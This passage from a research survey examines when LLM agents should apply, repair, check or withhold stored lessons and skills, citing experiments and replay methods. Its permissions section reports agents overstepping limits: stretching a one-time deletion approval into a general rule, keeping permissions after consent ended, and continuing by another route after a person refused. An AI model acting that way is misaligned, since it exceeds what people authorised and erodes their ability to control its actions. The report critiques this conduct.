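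CAVE-Mem keeps its original answer if no change passes all four checks. CounterMem uses a trained network to make the final choice. CAVE-Mem's last check resembles a paired replay, but it measures the benefit of a whole family of lessons, so it could approve a bad lesson if the family is beneficial overall.

CAVE-Mem scored 60.35 for word overlap with the correct answers on 1,388 questions about conversations, compared with 54.50 for the best competing system. On 300 questions about stories, its checks changed only 16 answers but raised the average score from 38.73 to 39.37, a gain of about 12 points per changed answer. The checks changed no answers on one set of 128 Wikipedia questions, so CAVE-Mem's two-point lead over the next best system there must have another cause, such as better original answers.

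Li also added the components one at a time and found that the largest early gain came from a step that corrects the form of an answer. Disabling the checks on answer shape lowered performance most on questions about one or several facts, while disabling the checks on time lowered it most on questions about when things happened. A lenient threshold for past benefit let through unreliable changes, and a very strict one blocked useful but rare ones. Because the step that corrects the form of answers also proposes changes, the tests don't separate the benefit of abstaining from the benefit of having better changes to choose from.

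Quan and Liu (2026), in *EconSkills*, provide a more direct measure of what happens when an agent doesn't abstain. Their agent looks up economic figures on official websites and has 50 skills written from its earlier successes. On 100 new tasks that each had a matching skill, supplying that skill raised success from 41.0% to 49.3%. The researchers then ran 360 tasks once under several conditions, including the 50 tasks the skills came from:

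| What the agent received | 150 tasks with a matching skill | 210 tasks without one |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 44.0% | 16.7% |
| One skill, marked as optional | 46.0% | 11.4% |
| Five retrieved skills | 48.0% | 14.3% |
| All 50 skills | 18.0% | 6.7% |

The agent was told to ignore the optional skill if it didn't fit the page, but the skill still lowered success on tasks without a matching skill. In some runs, for example, a roughly relevant skill kept the agent on the wrong page after it had stopped making progress.

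For the optional skill, these results give a $G$ of 2.0 points and an $L$ of 5.2, so the formula puts the threshold at 72%. Only 42% of the tasks have a matching skill, so an agent that can't tell which they are should abstain. With five retrieved skills, $G$ is 4.0 and $L$ is 2.4, and the threshold falls to 37%. Supplying the five skills on every task should therefore help slightly, and it did, with 102 tasks solved instead of 101. Supplying them only on tasks with a match would have solved 107.

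Quan and Liu recommend withholding skills when none matches, but they didn't test a system that does so. The figure of 107 holds only if the system always recognizes a match. Differences of a few tasks in single runs could also be due to chance.

A program can apply some of this rule. *SkillBrowser* (2026) describes a search tool that returns no skill if the library is empty, every skill needs inputs that the task lacks, every candidate is missing a required capability, or no candidate scores high enough. For example, one of Quan and Liu's skills finds European Central Bank exchange rates and requires the euro as the base currency. A request for the number of yen to the dollar fails that condition, so a program can withhold the skill even though the request is also about exchange rates.

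### Repairing a lesson instead of rejecting it

A strict gate may reject a lesson that needs only a small repair. The household agents that Li and colleagues studied had records of successful runs that used outdated commands. The researchers translated the old commands with a fixed table that changed exact matches and left everything else alone. These are the success rates on 134 tasks:

| What the agent read | Smaller Qwen2.5 model | Larger Qwen2.5 model |
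|---|---|---|
| No retrieved records | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Original records | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| Records with translated commands | 82.1% | 88.1% |

The translation changed only 19 of 877 lines. A gate that rejected the records would have brought the smaller model's success rate back to 72.4%, almost ten points lower than with the translated records. Cutting the original records to about an eighth of their length raised the model's success rate only to 23.1%, so the old commands caused most of the harm.

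Repair can also remove useful material. Li and colleagues' full method both translates and condenses the records. When the records already used current commands, the smaller model solved 76.9% of tasks with the condensed versions and 79.9% with the originals. On a travel-planning test, the larger model produced acceptable plans for 6.4% of requests with the condensed records and 11.3% with the full ones. Changing only the parts known to be incompatible is therefore safer.

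Skipping steps is a riskier kind of adaptation. Han and colleagues compared 779 runs that opened the right skill with runs of the same model on the same task without skills. Agents completed less of the task than they did without skills when they followed the skill poorly, and more when they followed it closely. An agent may adopt the file format that a skill prescribes but omit the steps that make it work. Some runs may have gone wrong for other reasons that lowered both adherence to the skill and task completion, so the comparison doesn't prove that skipping steps caused the worse results.

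An adapted lesson also loses some of its evidence. If an agent changes `>= 18` to `>= 19` for the club whose column counts years of life, the verifier's approval of the original correction doesn't cover the new query. The agent has to estimate the new query's chance of success separately, and could test it on members whose birthdays it knows.

### When a needed fact is missing

An agent may not know whether a column counts completed years or years of life. If it can find out at a cost $c$, it will follow the lesson when the lesson applies and abstain when it doesn't. The average result is $pG - c$, which beats both following and abstaining without the fact if

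$$c < pG \quad \text{and} \quad c < (1-p)L.$$

For the report, with a 90% chance that the correction applies, the limits are 18 minutes and half a minute, so the agent should check the column's description if this takes less than half a minute and otherwise follow the correction. For the deletion, the limits are 0.9 and 100 units, so the agent should look up the shop's policy if this takes less than 0.9 units and otherwise leave the borderline accounts alone.

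A lesson can include a step that checks whether it applies. In an example from *MemGuard* (2026), an agent stored the advice to search an order table by customer name and edit the first row. This fails when the site sorts the table by update time, because the first row may be someone else's order. MemGuard keeps the lesson out of active use and gives the agent advice to check the row's identifier before editing. Like the blood test before spironolactone, this check lets the agent find out whether an unknown condition holds.

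### When a condition has lapsed

A lesson that was right last month may depend on a tool or data format that has since changed. Suppose the chance of such a change is 2% each month. The chance that the lesson still applies after $t$ months is then $0.98^t$. If the gain from using a valid lesson equals the loss from using an outdated one, this chance takes about 34 months to fall below the threshold for using the lesson without checking. It takes less than five months if the loss is ten times the gain, and about a day and a half if the loss is a thousand times the gain. An agent should therefore check the tool or format before almost every irreversible action.

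Recording the tool's version with the lesson makes this check quick. For websites and other things without a version number, Quan and Liu suggest storing the date of the last successful check and checking again after a failure.

Agents may not check whether a stored lesson is out of date, even when they can use the correction once they see it. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026), agents had six memories and could look up the sources of two. One memory advised against repeating a discount that had lost customers, but a newer record had withdrawn this advice. Agents looked up that memory in only about one run in five, and in 116 of 150 runs they made the decision that fitted the outdated advice. When the experimenter used one of the two look-ups on that memory, the agents' decisions agreed with the newer record in 145 of 150 runs.

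The experimenter knew which memory was out of date, but a working system wouldn't know this. In a further experiment, a one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that limit a possible action worked about as well. This fits the formula for look-ups, because finding that a memory is wrong is likely to change the decision if that memory ruled out a tempting action. Showing agents the date of the latest source record did not clearly change what they looked up.

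Outdated advice is not always harmful. Cao (2026), in *Procedural Memory Under Change*, tested a small model with advice to buy the cheapest item in each category, including on tasks where a discount made another combination cheaper. In 32 runs covering several kinds of mismatch, the model made none of the errors the outdated advice might have caused. The prompts stated all prices, quantities and discounts, so the model could work out the answer without relying on the advice. An agent that has to discover such facts itself may be more likely to trust an old lesson.

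The form of a memory can also matter. *MemTransfer* (2026) compares ways of storing a warehouse agent's experience and finds that summaries lost more of their usefulness than detailed records when remembered routes went out of date. Even a correct update may not be enough, since *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes agents whose answers still lean towards an old memory after they have recognized the newer one. It proposes marking old memories as replaced, contradicted or kept only as history.

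### When the lesson is a permission

A stored permission needs a different test, because its scope depends on what the person who gave it intended. Suppose that on Monday a shop's manager lets an agent delete a test table, and the agent stores this as "The manager allows the deletion of unused tables". On Friday, the agent finds an unused table of old orders. Deleting it would save money, and nobody would miss it.

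Before deleting the table, the agent should check that its permission covers the action, and no expected gain should make up for a missing permission. The manager approved only the deletion of the test table. Results alone would favor the deletion, since a verifier that checks costs and lost data would give it a good score and paired replay would show a gain. The threshold formula can't determine whether the deletion is allowed, because $G$ and $L$ measure only how well an action turns out.

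Even if the manager seems sure to agree, the agent should still ask, because asking takes only a moment and the agent could be wrong. The manager might need the old orders for a tax inspection that the agent doesn't know about.

A stronger objection is that constant questions make approval meaningless. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants reported growing less careful and clicking through familiar prompts. An approval given this way is weak evidence of what the person intended. People can avoid some of these prompts by deliberately granting a broader permission. Copilot CLI and Codex, for example, distinguish approving one action from granting permission for a session or longer.

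Broad permissions can also be misapplied. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test of Janus, which includes an assistant that turns a single decision into a general rule. In the test, which used simulated users, a rule that suited one case did not always fit a later one. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes permissions that silently spread from one purpose to another and agents that keep a permission long after the person's consent has ended. It is unclear how often agents with long-term memory make these mistakes in practice.

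A safer record would specify the person, the action, the object, the purpose and an end date. Monday's entry would record that the manager allowed the agent to delete the test table because the test had finished, and would expire once the table was gone. An agent may combine several lessons into a broader one if tests support it, but it should never broaden a permission this way. The survey describes one system in which a user's stated intent can reduce what an agent's tools may do but never expand it. People also need a way to find and withdraw old permissions. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) recommends letting users see and remove what an agent remembers, because an agent that applies rules unprompted will also apply outdated or mistaken ones.

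Refusals also have an intended scope, and an agent can read them too narrowly. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit they had set. If a manager refuses to let an agent delete a table, the agent shouldn't empty the table instead, even though nobody has refused that command.

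## Detecting misapplied lessons

Suppose an agent has to find people strictly above 18, retrieves the age correction, writes `>=` and fails. The correction is easy to identify as the cause because the query contains the operator given in it. Most failures are harder to explain. The task may have been too hard for the agent, the lesson may be wrong in every case, or the agent may have ignored the lesson and made its own mistake.

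Chance is another common explanation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 software repair tasks and estimated that one agent would solve 52.9% of them at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. For more than a third of the tasks, then, the outcome depended on the attempt. Results still varied at temperature 0, which in theory makes a model give the same output every time.

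Outcomes vary more from run to run on some kinds of task than on others. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web-development tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other, with the same coding model at temperature 0. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) reports that 11.8% to 20.4% of desktop tasks switched between a zero and a positive score over three runs. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that at most 2.7% of simple tool-call tasks ever changed outcome.

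At the rate reported in *WatchPoint*, a paired replay of a lesson with no effect would still show harm on about 5.8% of tasks and benefit on another 5.8%. Over 1,000 tasks, that is about 58 false reports of harm. If a lesson really causes harm on 20 of those tasks, the false reports outnumber the true ones by almost three to one.

A success doesn't show that a lesson was applied correctly, since the agent may have succeeded without using it or in spite of it. *ConMem* (2026) therefore assesses separately whether a memory changed the response and whether the response was good. It counts the memory's effect as neutral if the agent made no real use of the memory.

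### Comparing runs of the same task

Changing only the lesson between two runs rules out several of these explanations. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, a study with Microsoft Research, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks from two benchmarks. For each task, they tested the benchmark's own skill and up to five public skills with similar descriptions, keeping the instructions, files, model and verifier the same. They attributed a failure to a skill if the agent failed with it but passed with no skill or with a different one. They also looked for pairs in which both runs passed but the skill increased both time and token use, and more than doubled at least one.

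After removing duplicates and doubtful cases from 665 candidates, the researchers had 307 failures that they traced to skills. In 182 of these the agent passed at a much higher cost, most often because the skill led it to run excessive tests and other checks. In the other 125 it failed the task:

| What went wrong | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent got a required element wrong, left it out or ran out of budget | 86 | Net exports as a percentage of GDP came out 100 times too small |
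| The agent put its work in the wrong place | 24 | It ignored the file path given in the task |
| The agent worked in a different software environment from the verifier's | 13 | It tested its code with a newly installed version of a library |
| The skill's description led the agent to use it on the wrong kind of task | 2 | A skill for building applications interfered with work on a library |

Dong and colleagues conclude that most failures come from skills that seem relevant, and that obviously irrelevant skills rarely cause failures. Their design made this result likely, because they tested only skills that resembled the benchmark's own and let the agent decline to load them.

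The count of two in the last row also uses a narrow definition of misapplication. In one of the 86 cases in the first row, a skill's example let users adjust how a program searches documents, but not the settings of its language model. The agent copied the example and left out the model settings that the task required. The example would have suited a task without that requirement, so here too the agent followed advice outside its scope.

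The evidence of harm is stronger for the 38 of the 125 failed tasks that come from comparisons with no skill. In the other 87, a different skill succeeded. The agent may well have failed those tasks without any skill, because the researchers kept the no-skill comparison whenever a failure appeared in both kinds of comparison, so the skill it used may have done no harm.

Chance could also explain some of these failures. The design allowed 3,444 pairs of runs, one with a skill and one without, and the researchers treated 70 pairs as candidates because the agent failed only with the skill. If they ran every pair, that is 2%, less than chance alone would produce at *WatchPoint*'s rate. The attribution therefore depends heavily on their reading of the records, where they looked for a link between the skill's text and the mistake.

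The researchers also built SkillTriage, a tool that assigns confirmed cases to categories. It gives GPT-5.5 the records of both runs and takes the majority of three answers. For failed tasks, it agreed with the human label on the broad category in 93.6% of cases and on the exact cause in 88.8%. For costly successes, the figures were 79.7% and 72.5%. Always choosing the largest broad category would have scored 68.8% for failed tasks and 62.6% for costly successes, so the tool improves on that baseline more for failed tasks. But the researchers tested it only on cases they had already confirmed, so these figures don't measure how well it would distinguish a harmful skill from bad luck.

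### Failures that skills remove and add

*Demystifying Agent Skills* compares three runs of each task: one with no earlier experience, one with cleaned-up records of earlier attempts, and one with a skill written from the same attempts. A language model sorted the runs in 528 such sets into 12 types of success and failure, which fall into three groups:

| Group | No experience | Skill |
|---|---|---|
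| Success | 312 | 326 |
| Failure in carrying out or checking the work, such as a faulty setup or wrong output format | 197 | 124 |
| Failure in using guidance or staying within limits, such as misapplying a skill or running out of time | 19 | 78 |

The success rates differ by less than three points, which could be due to chance, but with skills there were 73 fewer failures of the first kind and 59 more of the second. Reporting only success rates would have hidden both changes.

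The largest type in the last group, "skill guidance misapplied or ignored", covers 10.0% of runs with a skill, or about a quarter of those that failed. This type combines two errors. If agents misapply a skill, its recorded scope may need narrowing, but if they ignore a skill that would have helped, narrowing its scope makes the problem worse.

The labels are also rough. A human check found the 12 types well grounded in the records, but nobody checked all 528 sets by hand. The model labelled 10.4% of the runs in the first column as successes guided by a skill, although the researchers had supplied no skills. Either some tasks came with their own skills or the model mislabelled runs.

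### Changing the scope, the content or nothing

Hao and colleagues' system, DiscernMem, uses the comparison to decide what to change. It works with teams of agents, in which each lesson belongs to one agent. After the team finishes a task and receives its score, the system takes these steps:

1. **Replay.** It runs a paired replay for each lesson the team used, supplying that lesson alone. One run with no lessons serves for all the comparisons. A lesson is harmful if it lowers the score by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.
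2. **Check the scope.** A model compares the lesson's recorded use conditions and exceptions with what its owner could see before acting, including messages from other agents.
3. **Look for a defect.** If the lesson did harm in a situation that its recorded scope covers, a model compares the two runs. It must name a specific fault, such as a missing step or a wrong stopping condition, and cite the actions that reveal it.
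4. **Decide.** Harm outside the recorded scope calls for a change to the scope. Harm inside it calls for a change to the content if the model found a defect, and otherwise for no change.

For a scope problem, the system leaves the advice unchanged and adds an exception if the model can identify one that the owner could observe. For a content problem, it tries small edits and tests each on the task that revealed the harm and on up to three earlier tasks. An edit must score at least as well as both the old lesson and no lesson on every task, within the same tolerance of 0.01. If no edit passes, the system stops using the lesson.

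Widening a lesson's scope takes more evidence than adding an exception. Hao and colleagues let the system add use conditions only after a lesson has helped on at least two different tasks, but let it add an exception after one harmful use.

The ball lesson and the director lesson from the start of this report went through these steps as follows:

| | Ball lesson | Director lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Score without the lesson | 0.75 | 1 |
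| Score with it | 0.50 | 0 |
| Does the recorded scope cover the task? | Yes, it is another puzzle about moving balls | No, the question is about a composer |
| Defect | The agent acts in the wrong order | The system doesn't look for one |
| Decision | Change the content | Change the scope |
| Change to the advice | Delete the clause about a "reachable and valid" target | None |
| Later results | The score returns to 0.75 and a related task improves | The lesson stays in use and helps on later tasks within its scope |

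The rule in step 4 attributes harm to the scope only when the recorded scope already excludes the situation, so it misses scopes that are too wide. Suppose the age correction has the use condition "the query compares a column with a number". A strict request meets this overly wide condition, so the system treats the harm as a possible content defect. A content edit might still fix the problem by adding "if the request includes the threshold" to the advice. If the model finds no defect, the record stays unchanged and the agent can repeat the mistake.

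Hao and colleagues tested two parts of the system by removing them. In one test, agents no longer saw the conditions, and the system stopped using conditions and ownership to select lessons. In the other, the system accepted the first edit to a faulty lesson without testing it. These are the scores out of 100:

| Version | Planning puzzles | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 29.15 | 81.35 |
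| Without conditions and ownership | 27.40 | 80.20 |
| Without testing edits | 26.31 | 79.50 |
| Without either | 25.36 | 78.80 |

The order is the same in both columns, which is some evidence that both parts help. But each score comes from a single run, and there were only 60 puzzles, so the 1.75 points for conditions and ownership amount to about one puzzle. Every version also kept the choice between scope, content and no change, so the experiment can't show whether that choice improves results.

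The lessons themselves seem to help only modestly. Hao and colleagues report that their system beats a no-memory baseline by 12.76 points on the puzzles and 13.20 on programming with the AutoGen team, but they took the baseline scores from another paper. When they ran their own system on the same tasks without lessons, it scored only 2.72 and 0.85 points below the full version, so most of the reported gain must come from other differences between the two setups.

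### What a replay requires

A paired replay needs a verifier and a task the agent can repeat. Hao and colleagues note that this rules out open-ended writing, work that people judge, and actions that can't be undone. For example, an agent can't delete a shop's accounts twice to compare the results unless someone copied the database first.

Replaying tasks also requires many extra runs. A team of three agents with one lesson each needs four replays per task, so it runs each task five times. Repairing a lesson can involve testing nine edits on four tasks, which takes 36 more runs, plus runs of the old lesson for comparison. DiscernMem uses one replay of each kind, so it may add an exception because of a random failure. Running each replay three times would reduce that risk but triple the number of replays.

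Even a careful test of memory can fail to compare runs with and without it. Son, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, found that both sides of their early comparisons had run without memory because their system never read the records it stored. In another comparison, memory produced a gain of one point when both sides used the same code to extract answers. The gain had first appeared to be 37 points, mostly because they had corrected that code on only one side. They recommend counting how often the system uses its memory and checking that the requests sent on the two sides differ only in the memory.

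Earlier runs can also contaminate later ones. When Son and colleagues reran 100 questions, the store already contained a record for each one, so the agents could retrieve their own earlier conclusions. Anyone who replays a task to test a lesson should first remove what the system stored from the last attempt.

Replaying one lesson alone also misses lessons that work only in combination. Removing lessons one at a time from a full store can make useful lessons seem useless. If the store contains two copies of the age correction, for example, removing either one changes nothing. *UpliftMem* (2026) instead scores sets of memories, which gave a success rate about 13 points higher on one group of household tasks than scoring each memory separately.

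### Signs during use

Where a replay is impossible, an agent can watch for signs of trouble while it follows a lesson, such as the expected effect failing to appear. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a check that runs after each action and only reads data, so it is safe to repeat. After an agent changes a customer's address, for example, the check looks up the address. The result can be true, false or unknown. "Unknown" is necessary because some systems take a while to display a change, and an agent that treats the delay as a failure may repeat an action that worked.

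Checking whether a lesson had its expected effect can detect a lesson that doesn't work, but it may miss one that was applied to the wrong request. For example, the age correction is expected to make the result include rows equal to the stated number. If the agent applies it to a request for people strictly above 18, the result includes 18-year-olds and the check passes. The agent would do better to compare the result with the request, for instance by checking whether any returned row breaks a stated limit.

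Other signs include an agent repeating an action without progress, as the agent with the ball did, and a person reversing what the agent has done. These signs are reasons to investigate a lesson, but they don't identify the cause. For example, a colleague may reverse an edit because the instructions changed. Errors can also go unreversed because nobody notices them, such as a few extra rows in a report. Tang and colleagues' FGSE also keeps monitoring lessons after storing them, so it may catch problems that its tests missed.

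### Withholding a lesson at random

Researchers can measure a lesson's average effect without running any task twice if the agent handles many similar tasks. Each time the agent is about to follow the lesson, a program withholds the lesson with a fixed probability, such as 10%. The researchers then compare the average results of tasks with and without the lesson. The withholding must be random because an agent that chose when to ignore the lesson might do so on the hardest tasks, which would make the lesson seem better than it is. The spironolactone studies in Ontario and Tayside also looked for harm in the records of many patients, but they did not assign patients to groups at random, so other differences could have affected their results.

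The method still needs some measure of success, such as whether a colleague corrects the agent's report within a week. It also needs enough tasks. Let $p_1$ be the success rate with the lesson, $p_0$ the rate without it, and $w$ the share of tasks on which the program withholds it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% test, the total number of tasks is about

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{(p_1 - p_0)^2} \left[ \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{1-w} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{w} \right].$$

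Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks without a lesson and 70% with it, and the program withholds the lesson half the time. Then

$$N = \frac{7.84}{0.01} \times (0.42 + 0.32) \approx 580.$$

Smaller effects need far more tasks:

| Success with the lesson (80% without it) | Tasks needed if withheld half the time | Tasks needed if withheld a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 580 | 1,440 |
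| 75% | 2,180 | 5,670 |
| 78% | 13,000 | 35,100 |

In the first row, withholding the lesson a tenth of the time takes about two and a half times as many tasks, but only 144 of them go without it, compared with 290. That is an advantage if the lesson turns out to be useful.

Harm may be harder to detect than benefit. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) measured how supplying different memories changed an agent's score on a scale from 0 to 1. Useful memories raised it by 0.307 on average, but harmful ones lowered it by only 0.033. If scores vary equally in both cases, detecting the smaller effect takes about 86 times as many tasks.

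An average can also hide misapplication. Suppose a lesson raises the success rate from 60% to 90% on 95 of every 100 tasks, but lowers it from 90% to 10% on the other five, which look similar but which the lesson doesn't apply to. The average success rate still rises by 24.5 points, so the comparison makes the lesson look excellent.

Finding the harm requires comparing results separately for the look-alikes, for example by grouping requests by whether they include the threshold. A fall from 90% to 10% would be obvious after a handful of strict requests in each group, but a fall from 80% to 70% among 5% of the tasks would take about 11,600 tasks to detect. Son and colleagues had this problem with their stored records, which the agents could retrieve on only 24% of questions. For those questions, the effect could have been anywhere from a loss of 7.3 points to a gain of 4.6.

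Random withholding is wrong for some lessons, such as a reminder to check a patient's potassium before prescribing spironolactone, or a rule that an agent must have permission to delete data. For these, an agent can sometimes draft its action with and without the lesson and let a person compare the drafts before it acts.

### The missing comparison

Once an agent always follows a lesson, its records contain no similar tasks done without it, so they can't show how the agent would have performed otherwise. If the agent succeeds on 85% of tasks, the lesson may have raised that rate from 60% or lowered it from 95%.

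A lesson that never enters a prompt has the opposite problem, because no task reveals what it would do. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, express a memory's value for a given task as a product:

$$\text{value} = P(\text{retrieved}) \times \text{effect when retrieved}.$$

A memory that would raise the score by 0.3 but can't be retrieved has a value of zero, the same as a useless one. A system that deletes memories with low measured value will therefore delete both.

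Stored memories often never reach the prompt, at least when they are facts from long conversations. Behnam and Wang found that 54% of the memories needed to answer questions in one benchmark, and 67% in another, never did. Randomly removing memories from the store was little help, because 52.2% of the removals left the prompt unchanged. DiscernMem also leaves many lessons unused. In one store of 4,960 lessons for answering factual questions, 60% never entered a prompt during a scored task.

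Behnam and Wang's remedy is to reserve part of the prompt for memories chosen at random. In one of their examples, the system fills two places in the prompt on each of 90 tasks from a pool of 32 memories, so each memory appears five or six times. With random exposure, the chance that a needed memory scored higher than an unneeded one rose from 54% to 66% (guessing would give 50%), and the number of needed memories lost per 100 deletions fell from 10.9 to 5.2.

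The researchers had put the needed memories into the pool themselves. When they tried three practical ways of choosing a pool, almost none of those memories were included. Five or six appearances are also very few. If about half of all tasks succeed, the estimated effect of a memory that appears on six of 90 tasks has a margin of error of about 41 points. Choosing which memories to test can make better use of the available tasks. In *UpliftMem*, choosing tests by how much they were likely to improve later decisions raised accuracy over random tests by 10.6 points for one model and 13.9 for another.

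Even a good estimate of a memory's average effect is little help in deciding when to use it. On Behnam and Wang's second benchmark, ranking memories by their average effect over all questions put a needed memory above an unneeded one 58% of the time. Estimating the effect separately for each question raised this to 78%, but those estimates didn't carry over to new questions. A system therefore has to learn which features of a task make a lesson useful, as well as how useful the lesson is overall.

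Hao and colleagues acknowledge that later successes can't overturn an exception in DiscernMem that is too broad. Suppose the system responds to the composer question by adding the exception "the question is about a film". This would exclude every question about a film's director, where the lesson helps. DiscernMem never removes an exception, and it doesn't count a benefit as evidence for widening the lesson's scope if an exception matches the task. A system could avoid this problem by occasionally trying the lesson on old tasks that match the exception, where a wrong answer affects nobody.
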